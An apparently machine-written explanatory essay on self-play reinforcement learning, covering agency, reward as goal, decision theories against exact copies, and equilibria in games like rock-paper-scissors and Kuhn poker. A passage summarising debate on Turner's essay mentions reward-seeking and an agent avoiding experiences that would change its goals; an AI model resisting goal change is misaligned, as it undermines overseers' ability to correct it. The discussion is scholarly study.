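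AlphaGo Zero is a less clear case. Its network learns to copy the moves that the search selects, and Butlin denies that a system becomes an agent by imitating another system's good moves. But AlphaGo Zero's network copies moves from the program's own search, which is guided by forecasts the program learned from the results of its own games. There is therefore a stronger case for calling the whole program an agent than for calling the network alone one.

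Butlin attributes agency to particular implementations, not to algorithms, which suggests that the agent is the running copy. Two copies of one policy share the same training history, in which each side's moves were selected according to that side's return. This account therefore supports treating a copy's own reward as the return for the side it is playing.

### Is reward a goal at all?

All of these accounts leave open whether a trained network pursues its reward. In a 2026 talk on what reward might correspond to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward: it has to provide simple signals for learning, and it has to be what the agent tries to achieve. Self-play clearly meets the first demand, since the returns determine how the weights change, but whether it meets the second is more controversial.

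Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents generally don't pursue reward, and suggests that "cognition-updater" would be a more accurate name for reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash away. The robot doesn't need to think about the button for this to happen, so it may end up wanting to clear trash without caring about being rewarded. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task when the alternative is to do the task unrewarded.

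In noughts and crosses, a player receives +1 exactly when it completes a row, so training doesn't favour a policy that aims at the reward over one that aims at the row. AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't make Turner's choice, because its input includes the stones and the colour to play but no information about the reward.

#### What the critics say

In the comments on Turner's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that training should favour reward-seeking over time, because a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task. Turner had anticipated this argument in the essay, arguing that selection for reward is equally selection for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as finishing the task. Evolution also selected humans for passing on their genes, but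 most people don't aim at this.

Christiano considers the comparison with humans weak evidence, because a human brain is shaped by much more than a search for high reward. He also argues that an agent would learn to want the task rather than the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he calls "an extremely strong condition".

Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thought the match needs to hold only early on. An agent could come to like the task, the reward or both while the two still coincide, and a sufficiently self-aware agent might then avoid experiences that would change its goals. Richard Ngo agreed that agents may acquire other goals before training has explored everything, but thought Turner had overstated the conclusion. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on how a trained model's goals can differ from its training objective, thought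 the dispute was partly about wording, since we can call a reward function an objective and still hold that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations.

#### Where reward and winning differ

Christiano's strong condition holds in noughts and crosses, where a win always brings +1, so the choice between the two views makes little difference to play. It doesn't hold for OpenAI Five, which also received rewards for gold, kills and buildings. The small parameter change described earlier made OpenAI Five win more often but brought no extra reward, and training had apparently not produced it.

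This supports Christiano's view that training follows the reward where reward and task differ. It doesn't show that the network had reward as a goal, because a network with good habits for collecting gold would behave the same way whether or not it represented the reward for gold.

The rewards also covered events the policy may have had no reason to pursue. For example, each hero received a small reward whenever an enemy hero strayed from its assigned part of the map. If nothing a hero did affected where the enemy went, this reward only added noise to the updates. We therefore can't infer a network's goals from its list of rewards, even if training follows that list exactly.

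A later note by Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model to plan ahead. OpenAI Five was trained with one of these methods, PPO. AlphaGo Zero instead uses a search that compares forecasts of the final result and chooses moves that lead to good ones. The final result is also the reward in training, so the program optimizes an estimate of its reward as it plays. But this doesn't make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because there is no evidence that it would choose a recorded +1 over an actual win.

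### Does the policy want its current seat to win?

The best argument for saying that the policy's goal is to win for whichever side it is playing is that this predicts its moves. When a strong chess network plays White, we can expect moves that help White, and on the next turn we can expect the same weights to produce moves that help Black. Assuming that the goal is always a win for White would give wrong predictions on half the turns, and assuming no goal would give no predictions at all. Kenton and colleagues list Daniel Dennett's intentional stance among the traditional accounts of agency. It treats something as an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. A self-play policy easily meets this standard.

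Training and the networks' internals also provide evidence. Training selected the moves made in each seat by that seat's return, and on Butlin's account this kind of history gives a system goals. When Lin and colleagues made a Leela network represent a square as defended by the opponent's rook, the network became much less likely to make a winning capture there, so its choice depended on which pieces counted as the opponent's.

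However, a collection of habits that usually win would produce most of the same moves. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the network dropped winning moves that it nearly always still rated as better for the current player. A preference for safe-looking moves explains this better than a desire to win does. If the rules changed so that completing a row lost the game, a network with fixed weights would also keep completing rows, which suggests that its goal, if it has one, is to complete rows rather than to win.

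Changing sides from turn to turn also doesn't rule out the same weights wanting X to win and then wanting O to win a moment later. Lewis attributes some attitudes to a person at a moment, not to the person over a whole lifetime. While busy with graduate admissions, he knows that the work will end on a certain Wednesday. After that evening he will be content, although he knew the same dates beforehand and wasn't content then. He wants to be located after the end of the work. A copy choosing one move is like the person at one of these moments, so any wants it has can differ from the next copy's.

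"It wants its current seat to win" accurately describes the agent's behaviour in most positions like those in training. As a claim about what happens inside the system, it is most convincing for AlphaGo Zero with its search running, because the program compares possible results for the side to move before it chooses. It is less convincing for a chess network without search, which may rate one move higher and play another. For OpenAI Five, "it wants its team to win" leaves out the gold, kills and buildings that supplied most of its reward early in training.

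## Would a player try to beat a copy that chooses exactly as it does?

Decision theories disagree about whether a player would try to beat an exact copy. A player has a reason to try if it treats the copy's choice as fixed, but if it expects the copy to match whatever it chooses, it has no reason to prefer one strategy to another in a symmetric zero-sum game. Self-play updates resemble reasoning that treats the copy's choice as fixed.

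### Causal, evidential and superrational reasoning

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it would cause. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way, so they take both. Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by how well things are likely to go given that you make it. They take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that someone who could choose a policy in advance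 would also choose to take only the opaque box.

An exact copy raises the same problem as the predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two copies get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because it expects the copy to make the same choice and −1 is better than −2.

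Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, and called the idea superrationality. Ideal reasoners in the same situation should all reach the same answer, so each should pick the best of the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) points out that this requires a symmetric game, because otherwise the players' reasoning wouldn't be identical.

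### Rock-paper-scissors against an exact copy

Suppose a player and its copy play rock-paper-scissors, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the game is symmetric and zero-sum, every strategy, pure or mixed, has an expected return of 0 when the copy uses it too.

An evidential or superrational reasoner choosing a strategy against an exact copy can't find one that does better than any other. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is as good as mixing all three options equally. The reasoner's indifference doesn't come from a preference for drawing or a wish to spare the copy a loss.

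A causal reasoner can also take its own inclinations as evidence of what the copy will do, but it doesn't think that changing its mind would change the copy's choice. If it is inclined to play rock, it expects the copy to play rock, so it prefers paper. The same reasoning then moves it from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock, so it can't settle on any pure choice.

Most mixtures don't survive it either. Let r, p and s be the copy's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The expected returns from playing each option are:

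- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

If the copy plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the average returns from playing rock, paper and scissors against it are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. A player using the same mixture averages 0, but could get 0.3 by always playing paper. The three returns always sum to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and the player has a reason to switch. They are all zero only when the copy plays each move a third of the time.

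The uniform mixture is therefore the only strategy a causal reasoner can settle on. Against a copy that mixes uniformly, the reasoner has no reason to switch, but it has no positive reason to keep mixing either, because playing rock every time would also average 0.

### Every strategy qualifies, or none does

The same indifference arises in every symmetric zero-sum game. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) call a shared strategy superrational if no other shared strategy would give any player more. They prove that every symmetric game with a finite number of actions has at least one. In a symmetric zero-sum game, all shared strategies tie, so all are superrational.

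The economist John Roemer reaches a similar definition from Kant's ethics. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2018), each player asks, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone plays the same strategy, and no player would prefer everyone to switch to another one. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) treats superrationality as another way to reach the same equilibrium. Under Roemer's definition too, every strategy in rock-paper-scissors is an equilibrium when both players use it.

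Roemer wanted to explain how people avoid overfishing a shared lake or contributing too little to a public good. In such games, self-interest leads to outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative. A zero-sum game has no such outcomes, because anything better for one player is worse for the other. Kantian reasoning therefore can't make both players better off. Roemer also calls symmetry the mathematical form of a union of purpose or interests. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample, because it is symmetric but its players have no interest in common.

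A zero-sum game that isn't symmetric may have no superrational strategy. Such a strategy must give each seat the highest return it can get when both seats use the same strategy. Seat 2's return is highest when seat 1's is lowest, so a strategy can meet this requirement only if seat 1's return is the same for every shared strategy. In any two-player zero-sum game, therefore, either every shared strategy is superrational or none is.

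In matching pennies, no shared strategy is best for both players. If both show heads with probability p, the matcher gets (2p − 1)², so it wants both always to show heads or both always to show tails. The mismatcher wants both to toss fair coins. Tohmé and Viglizzo find a similar failure in a game that isn't zero-sum, in which two people want to go out together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.

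If a player compares whole plans, each covering both seats, it is again indifferent among all of them, even in matching pennies. Its copy follows the same plan and each is equally likely to get either seat, so every plan has an expected payoff of 0.

### When the copies share a payoff

Choosing as one is much more useful when the copies want the same thing. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. Both taxis get a payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one.

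If both taxis choose work with probability p, each has an expected return of 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1.5, when p is a half. Both choosing work with probability a half is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi does so, the other's expected return is 1.5 whatever it does.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. In a symmetric game where all players receive the same payoff, suppose that no small change to the shared strategy would help if everyone made it. Then no player can gain by changing alone, even by a large amount. The proof runs as follows:

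1. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action.
2. Let every player shift a tiny amount of probability to that action instead.
3. This usually changes nobody's action. When it does change something, it almost always changes just one player's action, because two changes at once are far less likely.
4. A change by one player alone is beneficial on average, by step 1, so the shared shift is beneficial too.
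5. The original strategy therefore wasn't the best among similar shared strategies.

For example, suppose both taxis always drive home and get a payoff of 1. If one starts going to work 10% of the time, the payoff rises to 1.10. If both do, they serve different groups 18% of the time, and the payoff rises to 1.18.

The proof breaks down at step 4 in a zero-sum game. If two copies that always play rock both shift 10% of their choices to paper, each wins 9% of games because of its own shift and loses 9% because of the other's. Always playing rock is as good as any other shared strategy, but it is far from a Nash equilibrium, because if only one player switched to paper, it would win every time.

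When the copies share a payoff, the gradients for each seat, computed with the other copies held fixed, add up to the joint gradient. A program that improves each copy's play in this way also improves the shared strategy, so the update is the same whether the copies reason causally or as one. In a zero-sum game, the total return is constant and its gradient is zero, so the program has to use the separate gradients.

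In OpenAI Five's games with full team spirit, the five heroes on a team shared one reward, while the two teams' rewards were opposed. Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to games like this by treating each team as a single player and holding the other teams' strategies fixed.

A locally best shared strategy can still be unstable. If one taxi starts to favour work slightly, the other should always drive home. Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared strategy in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, 36% to 60% of the best strategies they found involved randomising, which usually makes them unstable in this way. Labels such as "taxi 1" and "taxi 2" would let the taxis split up and get 2 every time.

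### One player who forgets the other seat

We could also describe the shared policy as one player who sits in both seats but, when acting in one, doesn't remember acting in the other. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one.

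He can't plan to take only the second exit, but he can plan to leave at each exit with probability x. He then gets home with probability (1 − x)x and reaches the motel with probability (1 − x)². His expected payoff is 1 + 2x − 3x², which peaks at about 1.33 when x is 1/3.

Now suppose he arrives at an exit. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the chance that he is at the first is 60%. What he should do depends on what he assumes about the other exit:

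- If he assumes that he will follow the plan at the other exit whatever he does now, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Staying on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. He has no reason to abandon the plan.
- If he assumes that any new probability would apply at both exits, he would rather leave with probability 2/3. That changes how likely he is to be at the first exit, which changes his answer again. The only probability consistent with this reasoning is 5/9, but following it from the start yields only about 1.19.

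Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions intuitively appealing and think neither is always right. However, they call sticking to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

Later work connects the two assumptions with decision theories. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines a causal equilibrium, in which the player doesn't want to change its current action if its behaviour at all other moments stays the same. In an evidential equilibrium, the player assumes that a change would apply every time it faces the same situation, as the driver does when he calculates 5/9. But the paper combines this assumption with a different way of forming beliefs, in which a trip that passes two exits doesn't count twice. The driver's calculation at an exit is then the same as it was in the bar, and he keeps to 1/3.

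The paper also proves that the causal equilibria are exactly the strategies at which no small change improves the player's expected payoff to first order. Gradient-based training also stops at these strategies. For the driver, the slope of the expected payoff is 2 − 6x, which is zero at x = 1/3. So a player can reason causally about each moment separately and still arrive at a good plan for all of them.

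This depends on the driver wanting the same thing at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of imperfect recall, in which the player is an organisation of many agents who act at different times but have the same interests. This fits the copies on one side of a game. In noughts and crosses, for example, the copies that choose X's first and second moves both receive X's return. X and O have opposing interests, so if we treat them as a single player whose return is the sum of theirs, that return is 0 whatever the player does. Every plan is then optimal, as it was for the superrational reasoner.

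A better model has two players, X and O, each of whom may forget its own earlier moves. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends causal equilibrium to games with several players and shows that one always exists. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) does the same for equilibria in which each player assumes that its other selves will keep to the plan. In these models, X and O still have separate payoffs, and sharing weights only limits which pairs of strategies they can use.

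### Copies that want each other to lose

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) discusses identical copies whose interests may differ. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The nationalists' preferences are worded identically, but they want different things, like copies that each want their own side to win.

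Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and how often she wakes depends on a fair coin toss. She wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, but on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with a drug making her forget the Monday awakening. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2 because she learned nothing new by waking, while thirders say 1/3 because only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads.

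Armstrong sets the probability aside and asks how much she should pay for a coupon that is worth £1 after tails, if she is offered one each time she wakes. Her two selves after tails can't tell their situations apart, so they will make the same decision. If the price is x and she wants the highest total for all her selves, she expects ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive for any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average per self, the limit is £1/2. Selfish copies would pay up to £1/2 or £2/3, depending on how we define selfishness.

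A selfish copy doesn't mind if the other copy gains too, but in a zero-sum game it would. Armstrong mentions this case only in a footnote, under the name "Sleeping Anti-Beauty". In it, if a coin lands tails, there are two copies with opposing motivations.

We can work out her price if each copy values its own gain minus the other's. After tails, both copies buy or both refuse, so neither gets ahead at any price. After heads, there is only one copy, and buying costs her x. If she accounts for the link between the decisions, she should therefore refuse the coupon at any price above zero.

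A causal reasoner would hold the other copy's decision fixed and conclude that buying the coupon puts her ahead by 1 − x after tails. If she is also a thirder, she expects ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x, so she would pay up to £2/3. But the other copy does the same, so neither gets ahead after tails, and she still loses x after heads. She therefore does better here by taking into account the link between the copies' decisions, even though the copies are enemies. The strategies are not tied here because the coupon also matters when there is no opponent. In rock-paper-scissors there is always an opponent, so the strategies remain tied.

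Armstrong uses the term "linking" for a restriction on the decisions that two agents can make together. Some linkings come true if both agents believe them. Two identical agents who believe that they will decide alike do so, because they reason in the same way from the same belief. For the same reason, they are wrong if they believe that they will decide differently. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts the linkings that come true and picks the best option given them. This doesn't help it beat a copy at rock-paper-scissors, because it would need the linking "the copy plays rock when I play paper", which is false if the two decide alike. Armstrong notes that identical agents who pursue identical strategies can't expect to gain at each other's expense.

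Armstrong also anticipates the objection that linking copies assumes evidential reasoning from the start. With the right beliefs, causal reasoning can sometimes do equally well. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers games in which Beauty's total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each awakening. It proves that a causal thirder gets the highest payoff she could have planned for. A causal halfer can do worse because she gives too little weight to coin tosses that lead to many awakenings.

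### Which theory does self-play follow?

A self-play update is based on how one seat could do better if the copy in the other seat kept playing as it does now, which is a causal question. The usual formula also sums a term for every action in a game, so a situation that arises twice counts twice, as it would for a thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Research on Newcomb-like problems supports this reading. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) studies problems in which rewards depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on its action. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the learner takes one box. Taking one box gives an average reward of 10q, and taking both gives 5 + 10q. For any given q, taking both is better by 5, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5q, which is highest when the learner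 always takes one box.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" examines value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. It proves that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no action would do better, given the policy, than the ones it takes. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which pays 5, while taking one box pays 10.

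They also apply this to games against an opponent who uses the learner's own policy. If the game is symmetric, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner can therefore settle only on playing each move a third of the time, like the causal reasoner.

Trying to beat an exact copy can lead to a very different result from choosing jointly with it, as a small change to the payoffs shows. Bell and colleagues describe a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Two copies that always play rock get 0 every time, while two that mix uniformly each win a third of the time and lose a third of the time, for an average of −3. But the uniform mixture is the only ratifiable policy, because a player that expects rock from the copy can still gain 1 by playing paper. In their experiments,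 the learners didn't settle on the uniform mixture either, and kept moving between the three options.

| Game against an exact copy | Best shared strategy | Where a causal reasoner can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Any strategy (0) | Uniform mixture (0) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Any single option, every time (0) | Uniform mixture (−3) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate (−1) | Defect (−2) |
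| Two taxis | Toss a fair coin (1.5) | Toss a fair coin (1.5) |

Many self-play systems use policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for future work, but we can apply the usual policy-gradient formula to their version of Newcomb's problem. Raising q shifts probability from taking both boxes, which pays 5 + 10q, to taking one, which pays 10q. The formula therefore gives a slope of −5, and the learner moves towards taking both boxes. The true slope of the policy's return is +5, and the formula misses the difference of 10 because it leaves out the predictor's response to the new policy. In self-play, an own-seat gradient leaves out the copy's response in the same way.

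Some experiments seem to support the opposite answer. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained standard reinforcement learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and report that the learners ended up with the maximum expected utility solution. In Newcomb's problem, that usually means taking only the opaque box, as an evidential reasoner would.

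What a learner does can depend on whether the prediction is based on its action or its policy. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one, because the learner sees that taking one box is usually followed by a large reward and learns to do it. In self-play, the copy's move depends only on the weights that both copies share, not on which action the learner happens to draw from its probabilities. Self-play is therefore closer to Bell and colleagues' version, in which the prediction depends on the policy.

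*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of actions. This would help in Newcomb's problem. But in a symmetric zero-sum game against the current copy, every policy would score 0, so the learner would have nothing to learn from.

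The comparison with causal reasoning has two limits. First, a causal reasoner that knew about the training procedure would expect the copy to change too and would respond to its next policy, whereas an ordinary self-play update responds to the current one, as if the opponent never learned. Second, in an asymmetric game where the policy isn't told which role it is playing, the updates from the two roles can add up to a policy that neither player would settle on, as in the version of matching pennies where both copies ended up always showing tails.

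### Does the trained policy reason this way too?

An update rule can resemble causal reasoning even if the policy it trains does not reason causally, or at all. For example, training could fill a lookup table for noughts and crosses with good moves, but the table would contain no beliefs about its opponent, and it would be odd to say that it accepts a decision theory.

Oesterheld (2019) makes a related distinction for agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on an estimate of how much good an action will do, the agent uses one decision theory to choose and the overseer uses another to make the estimate. Which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. In self-play, the game's code scores the actual result, so no overseer needs to estimate it. But the weight updates and the trained policy's choices can still follow different decision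 theories.

Language models make the distinction more concrete, because they can write out their reasoning. Suppose a model reads in its prompt that it is playing rock-paper-scissors against an exact copy. It writes that every strategy has an expected return of 0, so it may as well play rock. If it plays rock 90% of the time, and paper and scissors 5% each, paper has an expected return of 0.85 against the copy. Training would make paper more common, along with whatever text tends to come before it. That text might contain a causal argument, or it might just state a preference for paper.

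Training selects reasoning by the moves it leads to. In rock-paper-scissors, once the model plays all three moves equally often, each move averages 0, and the results no longer favour one line of reasoning over another. An evidential reasoner can also choose this uniform mixture, so even perfect play wouldn't show which decision theory the model follows.

We can learn even less from Go, because the players take turns and can see the whole board. Black's move causally affects White's reply, so a reasoner who knows the policy will usually predict the same reply whether it reasons causally or evidentially. AlphaGo Zero's search picks White's replies to benefit White, so it doesn't need to assume that White will imitate Black.

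The prisoner's dilemma would be a better test, because the two kinds of reasoner choose differently against a copy. But self-play on zero-sum games neither rewards nor punishes cooperation with a copy in other games. A policy trained this way might defect out of a general habit of playing against its opponent, or a language model might cooperate because of arguments in the text it was trained on before self-play.

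## Does the trained policy serve either side's interest?

The policy serves both sides if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, because it then guarantees each side the best return it can secure against any opponent. Self-play moves towards equilibrium on its own in games where a single skill rating determines the result of every match, but in games like rock-paper-scissors it can cycle through strategies unless the training method prevents this.

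### Games with a skill rating

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat whole policies as the moves of a larger game. They write φ(v, w) for the result of weights v against weights w, such as v's chance of winning minus one half. A game is transitive if every policy has a rating f and the result is the difference between the ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

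The earlier example with a single weight was a game of this kind. Any update that beats the current version must raise the rating f, so the new version also does better than the current one against every other opponent. Both sides benefit because the same rating applies to each, although the policy's return against itself stays at zero.

In a transitive game, a learner could train just as well against a fixed beginner, because the beginner's rating, f(w), would be a constant. Self-play has an advantage when the result depends on the rating difference through an S-shaped curve, as in the Elo system for rating chess players, because the learner always has an equal opponent. The slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. That product is 0.25 between equals but only about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time, so a learner that far ahead of its opponent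 gets about a twenty-fifth of the signal.

### Games that go in circles

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every policy's average result against all policies is zero, so a policy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Skill ratings can't describe rock-paper-scissors, because paper would have to rate above rock, scissors above paper, and rock above scissors.

Their simplest example is the disc game, in which each policy is a point in a disc and the result is:

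φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If each policy is a point on a disc, its payoff against an opponent is the product of their distances from the centre times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the policy to the opponent. A policy therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and a policy at the centre draws with everyone. If rock, paper and scissors are all at distance r from the centre, each a third of a turn clockwise from the one it beats, every win is worth about 0.87r². Reducing r keeps the same cycle but makes the wins smaller.

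The own-seat gradient is always perpendicular to the line from the centre to the policy, so self-play moves the policy around the disc instead of towards the centre. The table shows a policy that starts halfway to the edge of a disc of radius 1 and moves by 0.1 times its gradient at each step.

| Updates | Distance from centre | Score against itself | Against the previous version | Against the original | Against the best opponent |
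|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.50 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| 32 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.59 |
| 47 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.63 |
| 63 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.68 |

Each version of the policy beats the one before it, but after 47 updates the policy loses to its original version, and after 63 it has completed a full cycle. By then it has also moved farther from the centre of the cycle, so the best opponent beats it by a larger margin than at the start.

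### Most games are a mixture

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between policies is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The proof is short:

1. Let f(v) be v's average result against all policies.
2. Subtract f(v) − f(w) from φ(v, w).
3. The average of f over all policies is zero, because every win is someone else's loss. What remains therefore averages to zero for every v, which is the definition of a cyclic game.

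Suppose policy A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.3. If each policy's rating is its average margin, including a draw against itself, the ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Subtracting the rating differences from the margins leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. C beats A despite having the lowest rating because this 0.5 is larger than A's rating advantage of 0.2.

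The ratings depend on which policies we include in the average. With a different population, the same two policies could swap places.

Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, show that the cyclic part of any table of results is a sum of disc games. The policy can therefore circle as it does in the disc game whenever a game has a cyclic part, although it can still improve as it circles if skill rating has a strong enough effect on results.

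### What an equilibrium guarantees each seat

Cycles leave no best policy in the sense of one that beats all the others, but there is still a safest one. Let V(μ, ν) be seat 1's expected return when seat 1 uses strategy μ and seat 2 uses ν. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with a finite table of payoffs, states that:

max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of V(μ, ν)

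The left side is the highest payoff that seat 1 can guarantee itself against an opponent who knows its strategy. The right side is the lowest payoff to which seat 2 can limit seat 1. The two sides are equal, and this shared amount is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) uses the same equation for games that last many steps.

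A symmetric zero-sum game has a value of zero. *A-PSRO* (Hu, Li et al., 2023) proves that in such a game, a strategy paired with itself is an equilibrium exactly when its worst-case return is zero. A single strategy can therefore guarantee each side a return of at least zero.

#### Kuhn poker

In games that favour one seat, a protected player in the other seat can still lose on average. One such game is Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player facing a bet either folds or calls by matching it. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

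Harold Kuhn, who invented the game, solved it in *Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), partly by crossing out strategies that can never help. In one equilibrium, the players do the following:

- The first player always checks. If the second player then bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen a third of the time.
- After a check, the second player bets every king, checks every queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. If the first player ever bets, the second player calls with a king, folds a jack, and calls with a queen a third of the time.

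The six possible deals are equally likely:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The first player couldn't reduce this loss by changing strategy if the second player's strategy stayed the same. For example, when the first player has a queen and faces a bet, the second player is three times as likely to hold a king as a jack. Calling then averages ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

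*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists all the equilibria of Kuhn poker. The first player may bluff with a jack up to a third of the time, as long as it bets with a king three times as often and calls with a queen more often the more it bluffs. The first player's expected value is −1/18 in every equilibrium. A policy that plays an equilibrium strategy in both seats therefore guarantees an average of at least −1/18 in the first seat and +1/18 in the second, or zero overall if it gets each seat equally often. The policy favours neither seat, because the second seat's advantage comes from the rules.

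Strang and colleagues also studied Kuhn poker with policies that play both seats equally often. Once they excluded plain mistakes, such as folding a king, the rest of the game was entirely cyclic, and no remaining policy had an advantage on average. The cycle came from a trade-off between bluffing and calling.

#### Games with a bigger advantage

In larger games, the value can be far from zero. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated it for several such games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. In phantom noughts and crosses, where players can't see each other's marks, the first player can expect about +0.67. In a small version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, the value is 1, so a perfect first player always wins.

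Go with a komi of 7.5 can't end in a draw, so under perfect play one colour would win every game. A perfect policy playing itself would always lose as the other colour, but it would still serve that colour's interest as well as any policy could, because no policy can win as that colour against perfect play.

### Protecting a seat or winning the most from it

An equilibrium policy protects a player against the strongest opponent, but it may win much less than possible against a weak one. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bets or calls only with a king. The equilibrium first player described above still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand and gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes.

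A first player who bets every jack and king, and checks and folds every queen, would win 1/6 of a chip per hand from the timid player. But an opponent who noticed this strategy could call with queens and bluff with jacks, and would win half a chip per hand.

Self-play doesn't train a policy to exploit timid players unless its own copies play timidly. *AlphaExploitem* makes this a separate goal and trains a poker program to take advantage of weak play. Learning to exploit a fixed opponent isn't generally easier than finding an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning the best response to such an opponent is as hard as a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. Self-play, however, can find an approximate equilibrium of a small game in a practical number of matches.

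### Why plain gradient play circles the equilibrium

Matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins, but the updates shown earlier went past it. To see why, let x be how far the matcher leans towards heads and y how far the mismatcher does, where 1 means always heads, 0 a fair coin and −1 always tails. The matcher's return is xy and the mismatcher's is −xy.

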